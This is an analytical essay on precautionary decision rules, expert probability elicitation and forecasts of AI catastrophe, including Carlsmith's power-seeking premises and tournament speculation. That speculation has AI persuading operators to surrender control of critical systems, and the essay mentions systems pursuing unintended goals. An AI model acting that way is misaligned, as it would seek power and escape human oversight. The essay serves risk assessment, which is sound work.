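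Treating the lake has the worst possible outcome, a loss of 17, because the lake might die and the animals suffer too, so maximin favors doing nothing. But the maximum regret from doing nothing is 7, if the treatment would have worked, while the maximum regret from treating the lake is only 5, so minimax regret favors treatment. The maxim "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle which rule to use. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that officials forgo.

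### When the restriction might backfire

Farmers who lose one pesticide may switch to another that is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that this happens and brings the total loss from the restriction to 1,000. Each option now has a worst loss of 1,000, so maximin no longer favours either. If that total were 1,001, maximin would favour leaving the pesticide on the market, even though disaster is between 5 and 100 times as likely without the restriction.

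Minimax regret does no better. If the restriction backfires and the original pesticide would have been harmless, the regret is 1,000, which is more than the maximum regret of 980 from not restricting. Officials who follow the rule would now decide not to restrict because of a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The expected loss with the restriction is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 21, so the break-even probability rises only from 2% to 2.1%.

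Sunstein argued in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because precautions create risks of their own. A rule against creating any risk therefore forbids both imposing a restriction and not imposing one.

The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, replies that precaution has to be judged on balance. Staying indoors forever to avoid traffic would not be cautious, since lack of exercise is dangerous too. This is sensible, but officials cannot tell which option is safer without some idea of how likely each danger is. Read accepts that such risks can be partly calculated, but he thinks most decisions have to rest on values and rules of thumb.

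### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin's defenders do not recommend it for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) adapted conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. In Gardiner's view, officials should follow maximin when all of these hold:

- They have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
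- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

He illustrates the idea with a choice between two offers. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can estimate the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

The pesticide restriction meets some of these conditions. It gives up only 20, and a loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable. But the panel's range of 0.5–10% gives officials some information about likelihood, which maximin would ignore. If the panel had been unable to give any useful range, Gardiner's rule would have been appropriate.

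The restriction that might backfire does not meet the conditions of Gardiner's rule, because it no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. The rule therefore has the merit of not applying where maximin gave no guidance. Officials might try to make it apply by dismissing the 0.1% chance of backfiring as unrealistic, but if their reason is that 0.1% is too low to worry about, they are relying on a probability.

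The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. He argues that a threat is plausible if scientific arguments, such as precedents or analogies with known cases, support it, even if it almost certainly will not happen. But the dangers from the pesticide and its replacement could both be plausible in this sense, and maximin would again give no basis for choosing between them.

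### Sunstein on real uncertainty and the cost of maximin

Sunstein defends maximin against two common objections. One is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, because people's choices always reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that the behaviour of his two Labradors around cars and strangers also implies probabilities of some kind, but this does not show that the dogs, or officials, have any good basis for them.

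The other objection is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Sunstein answers that this assumes people know the worst outcome is improbable, which they don't under real uncertainty. His answer doesn't apply to the pesticide, because the panel rules out any probability above 10%.

He thinks such complete uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can usually give a range, such as "above 1% but below 5%", and check whether one option is better throughout it. If the panel had said 3–10%, the restriction would be worth its cost of 20 at every probability in the range, and if it had said 0.5–1.5%, at none of them. The range of 0.5–10% is difficult only because it includes the break-even point.

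Where nobody can give useful bounds, maximin's more serious problem is its cost. Almost anyone would pay a trivial sum to remove a possible catastrophe, so a rule may be trivial if it applies only when officials care little about the cost. Regulators mostly argue about expensive precautions. Gardiner believes that climate policy meets his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein expects a maximin policy to bring higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty, and he denies that anyone can care little about these. The two disagree about how large the sacrifice would be and how much it matters, and better probabilities would not settle that.

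The cost also grows with the number of hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other dangers that are less terrible but up to 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other dangers. Restricting 50 products like the pesticide would cost 50 × 20 = 1,000, as much as one harm. If each product had a 0.5% probability of harm, the expected loss from leaving them all on the market would be 250. At 10% each, it would be 5,000. Whether the 50 restrictions are sensible therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of harm, which maximin does not use.

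Sunstein suggests that officials ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much they would lose by avoiding the worse one. He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Officials following maximin would ban it, which seems foolish if $10 million is a tolerable loss. By the same reasoning, paying 20 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000 looks reasonable. This is a crude form of cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it works best when the stakes are this lopsided. Sunstein concedes that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, but he still favours strong protection against catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait for more information.

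Read goes further and argues that the less people know, the stronger the case for acting, because unreliable models mean that the outcome could be much worse than predicted. This can be right when the doubt is about how bad the harm would be. If the pesticide has a 1% probability of causing a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, and the restriction is not worth 20. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the loss would be 10,000 instead, the expected loss becomes

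0.01 × (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 10,000) = 28,

and it is. Doubt about the probability itself does not work so neatly in favour of precaution, because a wider range usually has a lower bottom as well as a higher top. Officials may also know just as little about what a restriction would do.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

Peterson (2007) argues in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* that the principle fails as a decision rule however it is worded. Vague versions give officials no guidance, and precise ones conflict with more basic principles of rational choice.

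Peterson begins with a drug trial in London in March 2006, when six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. Investigators blamed an unprecedented biological action of the drug and found no errors in how the companies had developed it or run the trial. He thinks a strict precautionary rule would forbid most clinical trials, although there is no other way to find out whether a drug is safe.

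His formal argument uses a minimal condition that he believes every supporter of precaution must accept. If two options risk equally bad fatal outcomes, officials should choose the option less likely to lead to one. "Fatal" here means only unacceptably bad. Because the condition takes account of likelihood, it can handle the restriction that might backfire. A loss of 1,000 has a probability of 0.1% with the restriction and at least 0.5% without it, so officials should restrict. But they would have to restrict even if doing so cost 900.

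Peterson contrasts precaution with a condition he calls Archimedes, which holds that if an option's ordinary outcomes get somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. Suppose one drug cures 50% of patients and kills 1%, while another cures 95% and kills 2%. A patient in severe pain might reasonably find the second drug at least as attractive, but Peterson's precaution condition requires her to reject it. He adds two standard requirements, that people can rank all their options consistently and that they prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. He proves that the four conditions cannot all hold, and concludes that precaution is the one to give up.

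In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that if officials know only that one outcome is "unlikely" and another "very unlikely", any judgment about which change in one would exactly offset a change in the other is arbitrary.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) makes a more basic objection. Supporters of precaution, as Peterson describes them, think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. They would never have accepted the Archimedes condition, so it is no surprise that the two conditions clash.

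Boyer-Kassem also shows that the most refined version of Peterson's precaution condition can recommend the more dangerous option, because it compares only the most likely route to disaster under each option. His example is a team sent to repair a leaking nuclear plant. For illustration, suppose one repair method could kill the team in only one way, with a probability of 5%. The other could kill them in any of ten ways, each with a probability of 2%, for a total of 20%. Peterson's condition compares 5% with 2% and so selects the second method, although it is four times as likely to kill the team.

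Peterson defended the theorem in a reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and later work has made his result harder to avoid. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), Stewart proves a version that needs only one pair of options in which it is acceptable to choose the one with a considerably higher chance of catastrophe. This version does not require an exact balance or a complete ranking of options, so Steel's objection to exactness does not affect it. The repair team case does not affect it either, because Stewart's precaution condition covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each.

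Nobody, then, can consistently insist on always taking the option with the lower chance of catastrophe while sometimes accepting a higher chance for other benefits. Someone who never accepts the higher chance is coherent, but would have to refuse the second drug even if it cured every patient who survived it. Governments have not committed to a rule this strict. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, and the Commission asks officials to weigh costs and benefits. Peterson's theorem is a good argument against absolute precaution, but his only objection to these official versions is that they are vague.

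### Steel's reply and its limits

Steel accepts that the general precautionary principle is vague and proposes making it specific for each kind of decision. Neil Manson describes and criticises the proposal in his review of Steel's book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

In Steel's account, officials should first avoid any decision procedure that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. For example, they should not insist on proof that a restriction's benefits exceed its costs before they impose it. They then specify how bad a possible harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify a particular precaution. Finally, they check that the resulting rule is proportionate, meaning that it does not recommend against its own precaution and that it favours cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

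For the pesticide, officials might begin with the rule "if there is a plausible mechanism for a loss of 1,000, restrict the product". If there is also a plausible mechanism for the restriction to cause such a loss, the rule also counts against the restriction, and officials must revise the rule. They could demand stronger evidence, such as precedents from similar chemicals. If the danger from the pesticide met that standard and the danger from its replacement did not, they could restrict the pesticide without contradiction. If both met it, they would have to look for a different precaution.

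Looking for cheaper precautions can matter more than choosing between decision rules. Suppose officials could require protective equipment at a cost of 5, reducing the probability of harm by 80%. The expected loss would be 5 + 0.2 × *p* × 1,000, which is lower than for either of the original options whenever *p* is between about 0.6% and 7.5%. That covers most of the panel's range, so officials would have much less reason to argue about which probability in the range is correct. Stirling's advice to compare more options before deciding has the same advantage. Maximin would still favour the full restriction, because equipment sometimes fails.

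Manson doubts that the terms in Steel's template are clear enough. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic, but not the effects of a carbon tax that would reduce world output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050. Most people would probably agree, but Steel gives no general test that officials could apply to a harder case.

Manson also fears that Steel would count the same harm two or three times. Steel wants precautionary values to influence the scientists' methods as well as the officials' decision. Suppose a panel believes that harm is 1% likely but reports 3% as a precaution. Officials whose threshold is 2% would then pay 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If they had also lowered their threshold as a precaution, they would have added their own caution to the panel's without knowing it.

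Peterson's own alternative has a similar weakness. He would keep precaution out of decisions and apply it to beliefs, so that people treat a new substance as dangerous until there is sound evidence that it is safe. He argues that in risk assessment, wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous, while wrongly believing it is dangerous seldom is. He thinks this attitude would have stopped the London researchers from giving TGN1412 to all six volunteers at almost the same time. But they did not need to believe the drug was dangerous. Even a small probability of a severe reaction was reason enough to wait and see how the first volunteer responded, because waiting would have done little harm.

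### Whether EFSA's approach conflicts with precaution

EFSA's approach is compatible with both the Rio wording and the Commission's. Officials can still act on a 1% probability of harm. For the pesticide, a 1% probability would not justify a cost of 20 on expected loss alone, but it would if the harm cost more than 2,000. Officials who especially want to avoid disasters can set a lower threshold. The approach conflicts only with rules that make probability irrelevant, such as maximin, and the worked example gives little reason to use those when a panel can supply a range.

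Stewart suggests that officials could use the range and still be cautious by weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution afterwards. For example, they could keep only the options that are best under at least one probability in the range, then choose the most cautious of them. If the range is 0.5–10%, restricting the pesticide and leaving it alone both remain, so officials would restrict it. If the range is 0.5–1.5%, leaving it alone is the only option left.

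This procedure puts great weight on the top of the range. If the panel raised it from 1.5% to 2.5%, that would reverse the decision. Since most of the experts in Cooke's studies were overconfident, officials should ask how a panel ruled out higher figures before relying on its upper limit.

Critics also fear that an agency with "1%" in its files may stop investigating, whereas one that has admitted it does not know might continue. Comparing expected losses does not justify stopping. At 1%, officials should leave the pesticide on the market and accept an expected loss of 10. Suppose a study could show for certain, before any harm occurred, whether the pesticide is harmful. Officials would then restrict it only if it was, which has a 1% chance, so the expected loss would fall to 0.2. The study is therefore worth up to 9.8, nearly half the cost of the restriction. At 2%, where both options have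 the same expected loss, it would be worth up to 19.6.

This calculation covers only research into the harm that officials asked about, so it would not have led anyone in the 1930s to measure ozone. The critics have a point here, because officials can easily mistake a low probability of one harm for a judgement on the whole product. Learning how often they do so would require studying how agencies behave, since it can't be derived from probability theory.

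Officials can reduce the danger by deciding separately how much monitoring a product needs. That decision should depend on the panel's probability and on how new the product is, how long it persists and how many people are exposed to it. The Commission already expects officials to review restrictions when new data arrive, and decisions not to restrict a product need the same review.

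## Probabilities of AI catastrophe under the same objections

Researchers and forecasters have put the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity at anything from almost zero to 70%. People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)". It is a subjective probability in EFSA's sense, but an EFSA panel that assesses a new additive can look up how older additives turned out, whereas there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity to consult. Critics object to p(doom) on much the same grounds as the followers of Knight.

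### Three ways to back up a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these forecasts. The two Princeton computer scientists accept that people can in principle give a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them a reason they could reasonably be expected to accept. If a forecaster announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before acting on it.

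Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar cases. A car insurer can do this well, because estimates based on different groups of drivers might differ by only about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

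Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain, but that assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid calculations, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the AI.

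That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". EFSA has faced the same objection, and Benford and colleagues answer that its experts base their judgements on evidence and reasoning, and document both. But forecasters of AI catastrophe can document their reasoning too, and it may still be weak. Narayanan and Kapoor found hardly any quantitative models in the written reasons from a large forecasting tournament. Participants speculated that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Some were less worried because an AI might look for resources in space instead.

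Narayanan and Kapoor's argument moves quickly from "no similar cases and no theory" to "no basis at all". A toxicologist who reasons from related chemicals has neither a long run of identical cases nor a complete theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree. EFSA would ask how wide a range the evidence justifies, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss single figures, which are the easiest kind of probability to attack.

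### The 2022 tournament and its first results

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting and a strong record at it. They spent months trying to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor give these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

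| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper figure is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower figure. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

If officials had to use one group's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters predict better than specialists. The first results from the tournament itself, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, don't support that preference. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and the two groups were almost equally accurate on these.

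On AI, the superforecasters did worse. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all of them. But they remove any reason to prefer the superforecasters on this subject.

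The experts' accuracy so far does not show that they are also right about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on risks up to 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants did not share an opinion about extinction. The typical participant also did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

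The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so errors cancelled out, much as they did in Cooke's panels. This counts against one objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw no clear reason why combining forecasts should help, since forecasters may share the same biases. But errors could not cancel out on AI progress, where both groups' forecasts were too low.

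### Surveys from 2023 to 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much larger 2023 survey of people who had published AI research. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,321 answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Both are valid summaries, since Cooke's equal weighting of experts gives the mean on a yes/no question, while the tournament's organisers used the median. An official could therefore be given either 5% or 16% as the researchers' view.

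The same paper's researchers also asked the audience at a public event at Harvard an adapted version of the question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that people worried about AI risk tend to go to events about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that milder versions of this affect every survey. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction, and in some circles a high p(doom) is a sign of commitment. Selection can also work the other way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so a low estimate from them may not mean that they considered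 the arguments and rejected them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That reason concerns policy and doesn't make low estimates more accurate.

The newest large survey used better questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a round held in May and June 2026. In that round, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one,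 in which it by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These are the median probabilities.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI will improve, and evidence on that arrives every month.

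Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to MIT Sloan, these experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The other panel had said 1% at most for the same date, but its threshold for catastrophe was 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, whereas this survey included harms with the potential for more than a million deaths. Adding the 18 probabilities would give at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

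Estimates from forecasting sites and individuals also vary widely. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two researchers with much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of extinction at about 50%, with no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show whether Williams is more worried than Irving, because only Williams's estimate has a deadline and a condition.

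### Can a track record expose someone who never goes below 1%?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when estimates of a rare event's probability differ this much, officials cannot use track records to choose between them, even in theory. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to have a 95% chance that F's average score is higher?

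Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such a habit.

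The difference between F and G is hard to see in their scores. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and F says 0.1% while G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by 0.009. If it does, F's score is worse by 2.3. F gains about 0.007 on average, but one such event happening cancels the gains from some 250 that don't. F's average advantage over all questions is only 0.000025, partly because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred.

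One weakness of the calculation is that Narayanan and Kapoor let F and G forecast different sets of events, so either might get easier questions by chance. A forecaster's score then varies by about 0.3 from one question to the next, which makes an advantage of 0.000025 hard to detect.

If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and most of the luck cancels out. The difference between their scores varies by only about 0.005 per question. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of questions is

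(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000.

The same method gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are therefore too high by a factor of roughly a thousand for one score and ten million for the other. Even so, a tournament that has settled 38 questions cannot feasibly settle 100,000.

But almost all of those 108,000 questions are wasted, because only about 1,100 of them concern events with a probability below 1%. An organiser who asked only about such events, for instance whether each of the world's countries will have a coup next month, would need roughly 1,000 questions. Fewer would do if G's habit were extreme. Suppose she said 1% for 300 independent events and none of them happened. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so people would have good reason to doubt her. Overestimation of rare events is therefore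 detectable, at least where there are many such events to ask about.

The test would still show only that F is good at estimating the chance of a coup. Her knowledge of coups wouldn't help her judge whether people can control a superintelligent AI, just as a microbiologist's good record with *Salmonella* doesn't extend to a microbe that nobody has released before. The track record is unhelpful here because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, there are no similar cases. That would be true even if a hundred questions were enough to rank the forecasters.

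Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so a cautious one will stay well above zero. Suppose she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally credible. Her best strategy is to report the average, 0.37%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. By the ordinary rules of probability, however, 0.37% is her probability of the event, and an official comparing expected losses would need that figure.

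### Why people give numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting answer that everyone who talks about the future has some estimate in mind, and that using words instead of numbers only obscures it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. They add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. The example also supports EFSA's preference for numbers, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, her listeners would not have known that she meant about one chance in seven.

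Defenders also point out that governments already have to judge dangers with few precedents. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but officials in a crisis still need some idea of how likely escalation is. Forecasts can help by showing how opinion changes as evidence comes in. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% probability to a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. This was a real success, but those forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border and would learn the answer within about a year, whereas forecasters of extinction by 2100 have neither advantage.

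A better argument is that numbers commit people to changing their minds. Imagine that one person puts AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. They discuss whether, in the next five years, someone will use AI in a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day. The worried person thinks this 80% likely and would go up to 12% if it happened. Her present 10% has to be the average of what she would believe in the two cases, so if *y* is her probability after five years without an attack,

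0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × *y* = 10%,

and *y* is 2%. She must be ready to drop from 10% to 2% if no attack occurs. The sceptic thinks the attack only 1% likely and would go up to 1% if it happened. The same sum shows that he would hardly move without one, to 0.09%. They began a hundredfold apart, and either way they end up much closer, at 12% and 1% or at 2% and 0.09%. If they had said only "serious" and "far-fetched", neither would have been committed to anything.

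This works only if people can find near-term events that would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the organisers of the 2022 tournament traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Two people who disagree at that level may each see the same cyberattack as confirming their own view.

One of the first readers to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways. They conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. It is hard to see how anyone can know this if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction. They suspect that when forecasters say 1%, the right figure might be 0.01%, but their objections to the forecasters' methods would apply equally if it were 10%. Unreliable estimates are a reason to distrust anyone who is confident about the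 size of the danger, including anyone confident that it is small.

### How Carlsmith built an estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is probably the best-known attempt to show the reasoning behind a p(doom). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business or persuasion, and that can make and carry out plans using a good understanding of the world. Carlsmith divided the argument that such systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

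| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
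| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Benford and colleagues list a method of this kind among EFSA's quantitative tools, namely probability calculations for an argument made up of a series of yes/no questions. The method also partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, because a critic can say which premise she rejects and recalculate. For example, someone who regarded the first two premises as certain but kept the other estimates would get about 10%.

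Multiplying the probabilities magnifies small doubts about each one. Few people could say whether their own belief in one of these premises is 40% or 50%. Yet if the first five probabilities were each ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if they were each ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Nobody could defend the choice between these inputs, but it changes the result sevenfold, and an EFSA panel would report the range.

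Adding steps to an argument also lowers its estimated probability. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything will give a ten-step argument a probability of 35%, even if every step is nearly certain. Listing more routes raises the estimate, as it did when the students saw more branches on their fault tree. Carlsmith's chain has many steps but covers only one route. It leaves out people who use AI to make weapons, for example, so even if every probability in it is right, the total for AI catastrophe is higher than 5%.

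Assessors also find it hard to fully assume the earlier premises when judging each later one. To estimate how likely humanity is to lose all power, an assessor has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That damage might shock governments into acting. Some of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected such warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe on the largest scale. But so much damage would also be evidence that the systems were harder to control than people had thought, which should raise the probability of the next step. An assessor who treats each premise as independent misses this connection and gets an overall probability that is too low.

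### The question, the evidence and the gaps

By EFSA's standard, a question must be precise enough that people could agree on a study that would settle it. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" fails this standard because the surveys have used it to mean extinction, permanent loss of power, the death of 10% of humanity and harm to a million people. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. A person could reasonably give 1% to one of these outcomes and 20% to another.

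The question "Will humans be extinct by 2100?" passes EFSA's test. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will be extinct, but everyone understands what a count of living people would involve, and EFSA doesn't require the study to be practical. A question about "disempowerment" doesn't pass until somebody defines the term. If people hand most decisions to AI systems that serve them well, for example, assessors may disagree about whether that is a permanent loss of power or good management.

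The phrase "because of AI" is ambiguous even when the harm is easy to count. For example, people could disagree about whether AI caused a nuclear war that began after an AI system misread a radar signal. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey disagreed about this kind of attribution. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the dangers from other sources substantial in their own right. In the scenario with rapid progress, the median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, but that figure partly reflects how each expert decided which catastrophes count as caused by AI.

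Assessors would also need to know what to assume about everyone else's behaviour. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. The natural baseline for asteroid risk is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy, so a world with "no safety work" will never exist. EFSA's panels would send the question of what to assume back to officials, who can ask for separate assessments under different policies. Williams's 70% at least has the right form, because it comes with a stated assumption about what governments will not do.

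EFSA's other condition, "at least some relevant evidence", is easy to meet, and the question of AI catastrophe probably meets it. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and they say that current systems show early examples of pursuing goals in ways their makers did not intend. There is also plenty of evidence about how fast AI is improving. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that none of this evidence comes from a superintelligent system, so it supports Carlsmith's early premises much better than the one in which humanity loses power.

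If a panel with the same views as the 2022 participants followed EFSA's procedure for unsure assessors, it might agree to rule out everything above 20%, but it could hardly rule out 0.01% or 10%. A range of 0.01–20% counts as an answer, and it describes the state of knowledge more accurately than 3% does. But the upper bound is 2,000 times the lower, and officials would make many of their decisions differently at 0.01% than at 20%.

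The panel would then have to list what it had left out. EFSA's usual assumption that the experts have overlooked nothing important is weakest for machines that may find strategies their makers never thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an estimate should include the chance that the assessment itself is mistaken, and that for new technologies this chance is often the largest part of the total. They conclude that such forecasts are bound to be guesses, since no model can calculate the probability of its own failure. The record of how often similar arguments have failed gives some help in estimating that probability, as it did for the particle accelerator, but it can't show how likely extinction would be if the argument were wrong.

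### A question about AI that passes

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The question "What will be the highest score that any AI model has achieved on it by the end of the year?" meets all of EFSA's conditions. The rules of the test define the answer, earlier scores provide evidence, and forecasts can be checked when the year ends.

The forecasts were still poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a top score of 14% in 2026, and progress on the benchmark outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. EFSA's conditions guarantee that a probability has a clear meaning, but they do not make it accurate. Their benefit is that people find out quickly when they are wrong. In a later round, described in the Institute's *Experts and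 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast another benchmark, the length of task that AI systems can complete. An official could compare each expert's successive forecasts with the results.

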